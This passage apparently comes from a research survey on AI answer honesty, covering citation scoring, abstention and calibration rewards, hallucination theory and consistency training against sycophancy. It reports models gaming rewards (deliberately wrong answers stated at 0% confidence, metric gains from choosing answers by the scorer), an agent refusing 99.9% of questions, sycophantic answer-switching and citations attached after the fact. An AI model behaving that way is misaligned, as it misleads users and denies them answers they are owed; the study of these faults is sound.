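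The answers from memory weren't much worse, though. They scored only two points lower for correctness on the factual questions, and they scored higher on the explanatory ones, 18.6 against 12.0. When the model was given passages, irrelevant ones often distracted it. When it wrote from memory, it often produced true sentences that resembled none of the retrieved passages. So the main drawback of citing afterwards was that the reader lost the ability to check the answer, and a better search for matching passages might restore some of that ability. Citing afterwards would still be post-rationalisation, in which a system writes an answer first and then attaches a citation that fits.

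A third approach is to select the evidence before writing. Michaels and Johnson (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at LongEval*, tried this on scientific questions that each came with ten documents, some irrelevant. Their system discarded weak excerpts before the model wrote its answer, then deleted citations that didn't support their sentences. The share of claims supported by the cited documents rose from 74.1% to 75.8%, but the increase was not statistically significant over 47 questions. The system also declined to answer more often, which lowered its relevance scores.

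Michaels and Johnson also gave the full documents to two stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Both nearly always cited documents that the organisers had marked as relevant, yet the cited documents backed only 41.7% of GPT-5.5's claims and 52.8% of Claude Opus 4.7's. Michaels and Johnson conclude that the models answered mostly from memory. That is plausible, but the comparison isn't fair, because these models read far more text with no filtering, and a single uncalibrated model judged all the answers. The results do show that a model can cite the right document and still write things that aren't in it.

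Gao and colleagues had more success with a simpler method. They generated four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic citation recall. In the sample that people also checked, this raised automatic recall on the factual questions from 75.3% to 83.9%, but recall as judged by the human annotators rose only from 74.7% to 79.3%. Nearly half the improvement appeared only in the metric they had used to choose the answers.

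### Whether the metrics carry over

*Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) compared eight automatic scorers with human judgements of whether cited evidence supported a generated sentence. The table gives results for three of them. Each number is the probability that the scorer ranks a random supported sentence above a random unsupported one, so guessing would score 0.50.

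| Dataset | Entailment model | BERTScore | MiniCheck | Best of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short claims) | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| ExpertQA | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| HAGRID (long answers) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

BERTScore measures how similar two texts are in meaning, word by word. MiniCheck is a model trained specifically to check claims against documents. The entailment model is the best scorer on short claims but close to useless on LFQA. Long answers alone can't explain this, because the same model does best on HAGRID, where the answers are also long but the cited evidence is short. Another entailment model, trained on fact-checking data, scored 0.72 on LFQA, so not all entailment models fail there.

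The scorer with the best average on the datasets already tested may not be the best choice for a new one. Ding and colleagues tried choosing this way on the first four datasets, using the results from three to pick a scorer for the fourth. Their picks fell short of the best scorer by 0.172 on average. Using MiniCheck throughout would have fallen short by only 0.044, but nobody would have known to pick it without the results from all four.

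Prompting a large language model to act as the judge gave more consistent results across the four datasets. Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.73 and 0.92, but it cost about a hundred times as much and gave no valid score for 15% of the items. When Opus and GPT-5.4 independently labelled 160 items, they agreed with each other far more than with the human annotators, so agreement between two models is weak evidence that either is right. Ding and colleagues recommend testing a scorer on human-labelled examples from the data where it will be used. That seems right, and it requires continuing to pay people to read sources. The audit compared scorers only on single sentences, so it doesn't show that a poor scorer would rank whole systems in the wrong order.

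### Training a model to cite

Developers also use scorers of this kind to train models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question many times, the scorer gives each attempt a reward, and the developers adjust the model's weights to make high-reward attempts more likely.

GopherCite, the system in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), was an early example. A program checked that each quotation appeared word for word in the source, and people judged whether the quotation supported the answer. A second model learned to predict those judgements, and its predictions served as the training reward. The system could decline to answer if this model gave its answer a low score. The program's check rules out invented quotations, but a genuine quotation can still be irrelevant.

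Later work replaced many of the human judgements with automatic ones. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents that write research reports, bases 60% of the citation reward on a combined score for recall and precision and 40% on formatting. It instructs the model that judges support to rate a statement as fully supported if "most information" in it comes from the source. A long sentence could therefore earn full marks even if the one date a reader needs from it is wrong.

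Rewards for citing can improve the answers too. *MCite-RL* (2026) trains a model to answer questions from images of documents and to cite by cropping the relevant region. Without any citation rewards, citation precision fell from 36.05% to 20.56%, and answer accuracy fell from 60.0% to 54.2%. When the researchers removed only the reward for the final citation, the model tended to crop far too much of the page, so the crop included the evidence but didn't show the reader where it was. *ATTRICITE* (2026) uses a stricter reward. The model reads a passage from a published paper and earns 1 if it finds the paper cited there, and 0 otherwise. This prevents padding, but an equally good source that the author didn't cite also earns 0.

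None of these rewards depends on whether the model used the sources it cites, although *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) trains models to report this in a closing line. The rewards also do little to train models to handle questions that the documents can't answer. When only correct, cited answers earn a reward, a guess never scores lower than an admission that the evidence is missing.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, designed a reward for this problem. They took questions with known supporting passages and removed those passages from about half of the examples, leaving others on similar topics in their place. The model must first decide whether the evidence suffices. If it does, the model quotes the key sentences and then answers. If not, it warns that the evidence is missing, and may add a best guess from memory, which earns nothing. The reward comes in stages:

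- 0 for a badly formatted response
- 0.5 for the right format but the wrong decision about the evidence
- 1.5 for correctly warning that evidence is missing
- 1.5 for correctly judging that it suffices, plus a bonus for accurate quotation and a correct answer

On questions about research papers, a small model, Qwen3-4B, flagged 42% of the unanswerable questions before this training and 75% after it, while its correct answers to answerable questions fell from 79% to 74%. Llama 3.1 8B was tested on questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. Before training, it flagged 89% of the unanswerable questions but answered only 27% of the answerable ones correctly. Afterwards, it flagged 45% and answered 89% correctly. The training helped both models overall, but Llama went from refusing too readily to answering too readily. The training also needs examples in which somebody has already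 marked the key sentences.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained search agents to abstain, or decline to answer, when they aren't sure enough. The obvious method is to give a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and something in between for abstaining. When they tried this on an agent with no earlier training in search, a reward of just 0.05 for abstaining led it to refuse 99.9% of questions. Presumably its first searches failed so often that refusing brought a higher average reward, and it never learned to search.

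Their solution makes the reward for abstaining depend on the question. If an earlier version of the agent answered a question correctly with probability $p$, the basic reward for abstaining is $1-p^{\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that they call the courage factor. For $p=0.3$ and $\gamma=1$, the reward is 0.7, so the agent does better by abstaining. With $\gamma=0.2$, it is about 0.21, which is less than the 0.3 the agent can expect from trying. A further adjustment lowers the reward when the agent refuses too often. The agent also earns a reward for citing everything the answer depends on and loses some for irrelevant citations, so it can't succeed by citing every page it found.

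In agents that had first learned to search from examples, the method with $\gamma=0.2$ raised the share of attempted answers that were correct from 56% to 66%, while the share of all questions answered correctly fell from 55% to 53%. This trade-off is good for a reader who relies on the answers. But the reward reflects how hard the question was for an earlier agent, not whether the available documents are enough to answer it.

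A separate program can check directly whether the retrieved passages support an answer. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *SURE-RAG*, point out that whether evidence is sufficient depends on the passages taken together. If a checker scores each passage alone, a leaflet that dates a station to 1934 may look like good evidence that a bridge is older than the station, even if no passage dates the bridge. Their checker compares the answer with every passage, combines the results and decides whether the set supports the answer, refutes it or is insufficient. On a test they built by removing and altering evidence, it scored 0.91 out of 1, compared with 0.73 for GPT-4o. At spotting unsafe answers in another group's benchmark, it scored 0.33, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4o. So it learned to detect the kinds of gaps its makers had created, but learned much less about detecting errors that occur elsewhere.

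### Sources that are wrong, outdated or in conflict

Suppose the system retrieves both the old county history, which says the bridge opened in 1931, and the publisher's correction of that date, but the model cites only the history. Even a perfect check of whether the cited source supports the claim would pass it, and a reader who opened the link would find 1931 there. The reader would have to repeat the search to find the correction. Readers therefore don't have to trust the model's memory, but they still have to trust its choice of sources, which neither the historian nor the publisher is responsible for.

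Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, also try to check the choice. Their judge reads everything the system retrieved and runs a series of checks, stopping at the first failure. It checks whether the main claim has a relevant citation, whether at least two cited sources support it, and whether those sources are independent or one copied the other. It then checks whether the answer noticed any conflict among the retrieved documents and, if so, whether it reported which source says what and weighed their authority and dates. A good answer about Aldermere would say that the history gave 1931 and that its publisher later changed this to 1936. Requiring two independent sources is harsh on local history, where there may be only one, because an honest answer that relies on it would fail.

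They applied these questions to 256 answers from a commercial search assistant, all of which had already passed another check for correctness. In 85 answers, the citations traced back to too few independent sources, and another 32 answers ignored a conflict. Only 85 answers passed every check.

Zhao, Hao and colleagues then trained a small model to act as the judge and used its verdicts as the only reward for a model that writes answers from documents already retrieved. A different, stronger model assessed the answers to 512 questions. The share of answers that cited independent sources and missed no conflict rose from 19% to 40%, and the share that passed every check rose from 5% to 10%.

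## The view that a model should claim only what it is confident of, and say how confident it is

A citation shows where a claim comes from, but not how likely it is to be true. A model can cite a careful county history and a careless walking guide in the same flat tone, and for many questions it has no page to cite. Supporters of calibration therefore want the strength of each claim to match its chance of being true. Suppose that, given all the model's evidence, there is a 60% chance that the Aldermere bridge opened in 1931. The model would overstate the case by saying "It opened in 1931", but not by saying "Probably 1931, about 60%", whether or not the date turns out to be right.

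A stated confidence also lets users apply their own standards. A 60% chance of being right is good enough for a pub quiz but not for text to be engraved on a plaque, and the model usually can't tell which use the user has in mind. If the chance is too low for any likely use, the model should abstain. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares this with how people treat legal questions. Suppose someone injured in an accident asks how long they have to file a claim. A friend who has only watched a lot of lawyer shows should say "I don't know", while a friend who has just filed a case in the same court might reasonably answer.

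### Calibration and the Brier score

The usual illustration of calibration is a weather forecaster. If she is calibrated, it rains on 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain, on 80% of the days for which she gives 80%, and so on. To measure how far a model falls short of this, researchers usually sort its answers into bins by stated confidence and compute the expected calibration error,

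$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m-\text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

where $n_m$ of the $N$ answers fall into bin $m$. If a model gives 50 answers at 90% confidence and gets 35 right, and gives another 50 at 60% and gets 30 right, its error is $0.5\times0.2+0.5\times0=0.10$.

A model that gets 60% of questions right could state 60% confidence every time and have a calibration error of zero, but nobody could use those numbers to decide which answers to trust. The Brier score measures both calibration and how well the stated confidences separate right answers from wrong ones. For a stated confidence $q$, it is $(q-a)^2$, where $a$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so lower is better. The model that always states 60% averages 0.24. A model with the same accuracy that states 90% for half the questions and 30% for the rest, and is right at those rates, averages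 0.15.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that the true probability gives the best expected score. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

and this is lowest at $q=p$. The table shows the expected penalty for an answer with a 60% chance of being right, and compares it with a penalty equal to the plain difference between $q$ and $a$.

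| Stated confidence | Brier penalty if right | Brier penalty if wrong | Expected Brier penalty | Expected plain difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

If a model is 60% confident in a claim, scoring it by the plain difference between its stated confidence and the outcome favours claiming certainty. Squaring the difference penalises confident errors more heavily, so stating 60% gives the best expected score.

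The probabilities of an answer's tokens can be a poor measure of the model's confidence in that answer. A model may be able to word the same answer in many ways, each with its own probability. A model that reasons before answering has also usually settled on an answer by the time it writes it down, so it assigns the final tokens probabilities close to 1. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports a calibration error of 0.36 for these probabilities. Most of the methods below therefore train or ask the model to state its confidence in words, or to show it by abstaining.

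### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers trace such guesses to the first stage of training and to the tests developers later use to judge their models.

The first part of their argument links generating statements to classifying them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and the other half are random errors. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this test, if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

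$$\text{generation errors}\;\ge\;2\times\text{classification errors}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

where both kinds of error are rates and $|V|$ is the number of valid statements. A model that generates well puts nearly all its probability on valid statements, so it would also classify well. If it gets 20% of the test wrong, then at least 40% of what it generates is wrong, minus the last two terms. For birthdays, $|V|/|E|$ is tiny, because each person has 364 wrong dates. The term $\delta$ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it counts as valid and their share of the training text. Training pushes $\delta$ towards zero, because while there is a gap, simply rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its predictions.

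Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it has never seen. To estimate how many it has missed, Kalai and colleagues use a method of Alan Turing's. If 20 of a birdwatcher's first 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next sighting is of a new species is about 20%. In the same way, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The precise bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

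$$\text{generation errors}\;\ge\;s-\frac{2}{|E|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

where $s$ is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, $N$ is the number of examples, and $|E|$ is now the number of wrong answers to each question. With $s=0.2$ and 100 million examples, the bound is about 18% before subtracting $\delta$. With one million it is only about 8%, so the simple version of the rule needs a lot of data.

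This explains why models rarely get a country's capital wrong but often invent the details of an obscure person's life. It doesn't explain the invented references to books and articles that models have been notorious for, because published works tend to appear in many places. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later version of the argument, Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

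OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that the argument does not make hallucination inevitable either, because a model can abstain. The bound applies to models that imitate their training text closely (those with a small $\delta$). A model that replaces its guesses with "I don't know" imitates the text less closely, but the claims it still makes can be perfectly calibrated in the sense that matters to a reader.

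Later training could teach models to do this, but most tests discourage it. If a test gives one mark for a right answer and none for anything else, "I don't know" scores zero, while a random guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a mark on average. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers this way. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini gets more than three quarters of its answers wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, but its accuracy is slightly lower, so a developer who chose between them on accuracy would pick the less reliable model.

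### Telling the model what a mistake costs

Kalai and colleagues propose adding an instruction to existing tests, which tells the model to answer only if its confidence is above a target $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. An answer with a chance $p$ of being right then earns on average

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ is above $t$. With $t=0.75$, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 60% sure would expect $0.6-0.4\times3=-0.6$ points from answering, so it should abstain. At 80%, it would expect $0.8-0.2\times3=0.2$, so it should answer. A target of 0.9 makes the penalty 9 points, and a target of 0 brings back ordinary marking.

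In 2026, they tried this on four of the best models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary marking, this method lowered every model's accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini. When the instructions stated the marking scheme, the method raised every model's score at every penalty. Kalai and colleagues see this as evidence that stated penalties would encourage developers to adopt such methods.

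However, the models weren't good at following the targets without the extra check. When a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without it, so they would have done better to answer "I don't know" to everything. Real users also rarely state a target, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so a model still has to estimate how much an error would matter.

Zong and colleagues put instructions of this kind in the prompt, without retraining the model. They ask the model to state its confidence, offer it 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, and add principles such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence". With these points, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model's chance of being right is above 70%. They then ask the model for its best guess on every question it declined, to count how many it would have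 got right.

On questions about little-known facts, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the time with this prompt. It withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and gave 81% of those that were right. But 36% of the answers it gave were wrong, whereas a calibrated model that answered only when more than 70% confident would get at most 30% wrong. Simply telling the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain worked less well, because GPT-5 mini answered only 29% of questions and the much weaker Llama 3 8B answered almost none.

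### Rewards for abstaining and for stating confidence

Developers can also penalize wrong answers during training. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) give the model a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and $r$ for "I don't know". If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering has an expected reward of $2p-1$, so the model should answer when $p>(1+r)/2$. For $r=0.3$, that threshold is 65%.

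This works only if the model can tell its good answers from its bad ones. Granite-3.3-2B, a small model, got 46.8% of a set of medical exam questions right before training, so answering everything would score about $-0.06$ per question. If every question looks equally hard to the model, it should answer them all when $r=-0.25$ and none when $r=0$. The trained model came close to this, saying "I don't know" to 7% of questions at $r=-0.25$, 78% at $r=0$ and 100% at $r=0.3$. On open-ended mathematics problems, the same model almost never abstained before training, so training had almost no abstentions to reinforce, and at $r=-0.25$ it ended up never abstaining.

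Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR, has the model give an answer and then a confidence $q$. Its reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty:

$$R=a-(q-a)^2$$

If the model states its true chance $p$ of being right, its expected reward is $p-p(1-p)=p^2$. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36, and one with an 80% chance has an expected reward of 0.64, so the reward favors both finding the best answer and stating its chance of being right honestly.

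They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that need facts from two passages, and removed one or both passages from two thirds of the examples. Ordinary training on right and wrong answers brought accuracy to 63.0% but left a calibration error of 0.37, as we would expect from a model that always claims to be certain. RLCR reached almost the same accuracy, 62.1%, and cut the error to 0.03. On mathematics, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

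The two parts of the reward need careful balancing, because a model can easily be calibrated by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, which incurs no penalty under the Brier score. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) worked out which rewards make this worthwhile and trained models on each. The table shows the expected reward for an honest attempt with a 30% chance of success. A deliberate error at 0% confidence receives a reward of 0 in every row. The last two columns give the accuracy of a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, on easy and hard questions after training.

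| Reward | If right | If wrong | Honest attempt at 30% | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | $1$ | $0$ | 0.30 | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | $1-(1-q)^2$ | $-q^2$ | 0.09 | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Double Brier penalty | $1-2(1-q)^2$ | $-2q^2$ | −0.12 | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Logarithmic penalty | $1+\ln q$ | $\ln(1-q)$ | −0.31 | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty alone | $-(1-q)^2$ | $-q^2$ | −0.21 | 0% | 0% |

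Under the double penalty, a deliberate error scores better than an honest attempt whenever the chance of success is below 50%. Under the logarithmic penalty, the threshold is about 65%. This fits the pattern in the table, where the double penalty lowered accuracy mainly on the hard questions. Some models answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. But models don't always follow this incentive. The double penalty barely lowered accuracy on one set of mathematics problems, but brought it down to nearly zero on another.

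Tan and colleagues also show that rewards like RLCR's are confidence targets in another form. If a model faces every target $t$ at once, with weight $w(t)$, and answers at those below its stated confidence $q$, its rewards add up to

$$\text{right: }\int_0^q w(t)\,dt\qquad\text{wrong: }-\int_0^q w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt$$

Setting $w(t)=2(1-t)$ gives exactly the RLCR rewards in the table. Stating 60% therefore amounts to giving the answer to everyone who requires less than 60% confidence and withholding it from everyone who requires more. Other weights penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse, and the trained models mostly leaned in the predicted direction.

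### One model for every confidence target

A fixed reward for abstaining builds in one level of caution, but users need different levels. An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, therefore put a random target in each training prompt and used the matching penalty, $t/(1-t)$. But the model behaved almost identically whatever the target. Its developers blamed the difficulty of learning so many targets at once, and other researchers suggested that a single model lacked the capacity.

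He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found a simpler cause in how the training algorithm compares a group of attempts at the same question. It strengthens each attempt in proportion to

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

where $R_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $\bar R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation for the group. Suppose half the attempts are right and half are wrong. At a target of 0.5, the rewards are 1 and −1, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so $A$ is 1 for the right answers and −1 for the wrong ones. At a target of 0.9, the rewards are 1 and −9, with a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 5, so $A$ is again 1 and −1. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the larger penalty. Only groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions can escape this, and they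 were rare.

He and colleagues removed the division, so $A$ becomes 5 and −5 at the higher target. High targets then dominated training and made it unstable, so they multiplied all the rewards at target $t$ by $(1-t)^b$. This leaves the best decision unchanged because it scales every outcome equally. With $b=0$ throughout, the abstention rate swung sharply during training, and with $b=1$ the model again failed to distinguish the targets. They therefore raised $b$ gradually from 0 to 1.

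The resulting method, RLEC, makes one model respond to different accuracy targets. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, a model with four billion weights went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. The accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. At this size, RLEC came closer to the requested accuracy than RLCR, which needs a separate rule to turn its stated confidence into a decision, but RLEC earned a lower overall score. With a larger model, RLEC did better on both measures.

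### Adding retrieval

Calibration and retrieval can work together, since a model may misread the passages it retrieves or find nothing useful in them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, train a model that reads five retrieved passages and then answers or abstains. They take the average probability of the answer's tokens as its confidence $c$, and reward an answer with

$$2a-1-0.5\,(c-a)^2$$

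A wrong answer given with 90% confidence receives a reward of about −1.41, and one given with 30% confidence receives about −1.05. The second term can only lower a wrong answer's reward below −1, so a model never gains reward by answering wrongly on purpose.

The method sets the reward for abstaining by using the right and wrong answers in the group to calculate the probability $u$ that the model's success rate on the question is below one half. The reward is $0.5(2u-1)$. Suppose the model abstains twice, answers correctly once and answers wrongly five times. If every success rate was equally likely beforehand, $u$ is about 0.94 and each abstention gets a reward of about 0.44. With five right answers and one wrong, the reward would be about $-0.44$.

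On three sets of questions, 68.7% of the answers Llama 3 8B gave were right with this method, compared with 64.6% with fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 65.2% and 60.3%. Calibration error fell by an average of 30.8% after training, but it still ranged from 0.13 to 0.35. The method is better at deciding when to answer than at producing a usable probability.

### Whether calibration carries over to new subjects

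Damani and colleagues' calibration error of 0.03 was for the kind of question used in training. On six other sets of questions, the same model's error averaged 0.21. This was much lower than the 0.46 after ordinary training or the 0.40 before any training, but with an error that large, answers given with 80% confidence might be right only 60% of the time. The error of a separate program trained to predict which answers were right also rose on these questions, from 0.07 to 0.24.

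Accuracy targets are especially hard to meet on obscure facts. On a version of SimpleQA, He and colleagues' larger model answered only 8.3% of questions correctly when it had to answer all of them. When it could abstain, the accuracy of its answers still fell short of the target by an average of 37 percentage points, about the same as for RLCR. The same model met its targets on average in competition mathematics. He and colleagues suggest that the errors on SimpleQA come from missing knowledge, so confidence control can do little to help.

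A failed calculation or a missing passage leaves a trace in the text that the model can take into account, but a false date may look just like a true one. These models are least able to judge their own answers on facts like the date of the Aldermere bridge, so retrieval would probably help more there than further confidence training. Even with retrieval, though, confidence learned on one kind of question may not carry over to another. A CalibraRL model trained on trivia questions gave slightly more wrong answers than right ones when tested on questions that combine several documents.

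### What abstention costs

Jha and colleagues' larger model, Qwen-3-4B, got 67.5% of the medical questions right and 32.5% wrong when it could not abstain. After training with a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, it got 48.0% right and 10.3% wrong, and answered "I don't know" to the rest. Per hundred questions, that is about 20 fewer right answers and 22 fewer wrong ones. The test had only around 100 questions, so these figures are rough, but the results for CalibraRL show a similar trade-off. The table gives the shares for Llama 3 8B on one set of search questions, calculated from the reported accuracy of its answers and its rate of wrong answers.

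| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers only | 49.5% | 50.5% | under 0.1% |
| Fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1 | 33.7% | 19.4% | 46.9% |
| CalibraRL | 26.5% | 12.1% | 61.4% |

Compared with the fixed rewards, CalibraRL lost about one right answer for each wrong answer it avoided. This change benefits a user a good deal if a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, but not at all if the harm and the good are equal.

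Even a perfectly calibrated model can still withhold right answers. If it is 60% sure of each of 100 answers and the target is 75%, it withholds all of them, losing about 60 right answers to avoid about 40 wrong ones. Giving every answer with a stated confidence of 60% would keep the right ones, which is a good reason to prefer stated confidence to abstention when readers will take the number seriously.

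### Whether a stated confidence binds later turns

If the model says there is a 60% chance that the bridge opened in 1931, and it opened in 1936, the statement wasn't necessarily a mistake. Only a long record can show that the model's 60% claims are true too rarely, and the user has just one claim. The percentage also doesn't provide grounds for the date, so the user can still ask why the model chose 1931.

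The training methods also score each answer separately. Suppose the user expresses doubt without giving a reason, and the model switches from 1931, at 60% confidence, to 1936, at 25%. If its 60% claims are true 60% of the time and its 25% claims 25% of the time, the model is perfectly calibrated even though it abandoned the better answer for no reason. Calibration can also miss a contradiction between an answer and a conclusion that follows from it. If 1931 has a 60% chance of being right, the bridge has at least a 60% chance of being older than the 1934 station. A later claim that this chance is 40% would contradict the first answer, but errors in the other direction could hide the mistake in the average.

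A scoring rule could in principle discourage the switch. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization Are Different Facets of Miscalibration* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats sycophancy as miscalibration, in which the model puts too much confidence in the user's view and too little in its own. Under RLCR's reward, staying with 1931 at 60% confidence would score 0.36 on average, and moving to 1936 at 25% would score about 0.06. But the model would have to face such objections during training, and Damani and colleagues trained it only on separate questions. They did find that, when it attempted the same question several times, it was less likely than a conventionally trained model to give high confidence to contradictory answers. But it started each attempt afresh, with no earlier claim to keep and no user objecting.

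## The view that a model should be trained to give consistent answers

Like the calibration methods, most training scores a model's answers one at a time, so two answers can contradict each other without lowering either score. Suppose a user asks when the railway station at Aldermere opened, and the model correctly says 1934. Another user asks the same question but adds "I always thought it was 1943", and the model says 1943. A rater who doesn't know the date and sees only the second conversation would think the reply was helpful, and would notice the problem only by comparing the two conversations.

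Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many persistent faults of language models are inconsistencies of this kind. These faults include sycophancy and failure to update related answers after learning a new fact, as when a model learns a corrected date but still gives answers that depend on the old one. Pres and colleagues doubt that more data will fix these faults, and want developers to train models on how their answers relate to one another. If this worked, models would come closer to keeping a claim and reasoning from it.

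### Scoring answers together

The proposal relies on a consistency function, $\phi$, which takes several prompts together with the model's answers. For two prompts $x_1$ and $x_2$ with answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, a simple version is

$$\phi(x_1,y_1,x_2,y_2)=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if } R(x_1,x_2)\text{ holds but }S(y_1,y_2)\text{ does not}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For sycophancy, $R$ holds if the prompts ask the same thing and differ only in what the user seems to believe, and $S$ holds if the answers mean the same. Developers can add this as a penalty to the usual objective and train the model to maximise

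$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\phi]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual objective, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the answers the model might give, and $\lambda$ sets how much a contradiction costs.

Suppose the model dates the station to 1934 in 60% of its answers and to 1943 in the other 40%. When the user mentions 1943, it answers 1934 only 20% of the time and 1943 the other 80%. Two answers, one from each case, agree with probability $0.6\times0.2+0.4\times0.8=0.44$, so the average of $\phi$ is $-0.56$. The model could raise this average to zero by always answering 1934, always answering 1943, or always saying "I don't know". It could even invent a complete history of Aldermere in which every date is wrong but no two contradict each other.

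Pres and colleagues keep the usual objective in the formula to prevent trivial solutions, and warn in particular about models that avoid contradictions by being too cautious. But the usual objective can favour 1934 over 1943 only if someone has supplied the right date or can recognise it. For an obscure station there may be no such person, and then the penalty just rewards the model for settling on one answer, whether or not it is right.

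Somebody also has to decide which differences between prompts are irrelevant. Pres and colleagues reply that judging whether two answers agree is much easier than writing a good answer, and that language models can do it on a large scale. This seems right for $S$, at least with dates. It is less convincing for $R$, because a remark that would be irrelevant if a tourist made it may be evidence if it comes from the county archivist.

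The framework's many aims include calibration, but the two most relevant here are that the model give the same answer when only something irrelevant changes and that its answers to different questions be logically compatible.

### Four ways to make a model ignore a cue

Researchers who want a model to ignore irrelevant remarks train it on pairs of prompts. The clean prompt contains only a question, usually multiple-choice. The wrapped prompt adds a cue, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?" They train the model to respond to the wrapped prompt as it did to the clean one, so nobody has to write or mark answers.

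Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) matches the output tokens. Developers save the model's answer to the clean prompt, then give the model the wrapped prompt and adjust its weights to make each token of the saved answer more probable. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) points out that the saved answers are always as good as the current model can produce, whereas training on an older model's answers may make the new model worse.

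Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced, matches the model's internal activations, the numbers that it computes for each token at each of its layers. Developers record the original model's activations on the clean prompt. They then train the model to reduce

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\bigl\|h_{t,l}(\text{wrapped})-h^{0}_{t,l}(\text{clean})\bigr\|^2$$

where $h_{t,l}$ is the list of activations for token $t$ at layer $l$, and the superscript 0 marks the original model. The average covers only the stretch of text that ends both prompts. The model therefore learns to process this shared text as if the cue had not come before it. To test the idea, Irpan and colleagues first copied the clean activations into a small model, Gemma 2 2B, while it read wrapped prompts. It then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%.

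*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) introduces attention consistency training (AttCT). When a model processes a token, components called attention heads determine how much it draws on each token so far. Each head gives every token a share, with the shares adding up to 1. A cue may take a large share away from the question. AttCT lines up the tokens that the two prompts have in common, measures how much each head's shares differ between the prompts, and trains the model to bring the wrapped prompt's shares closer to the clean prompt's.

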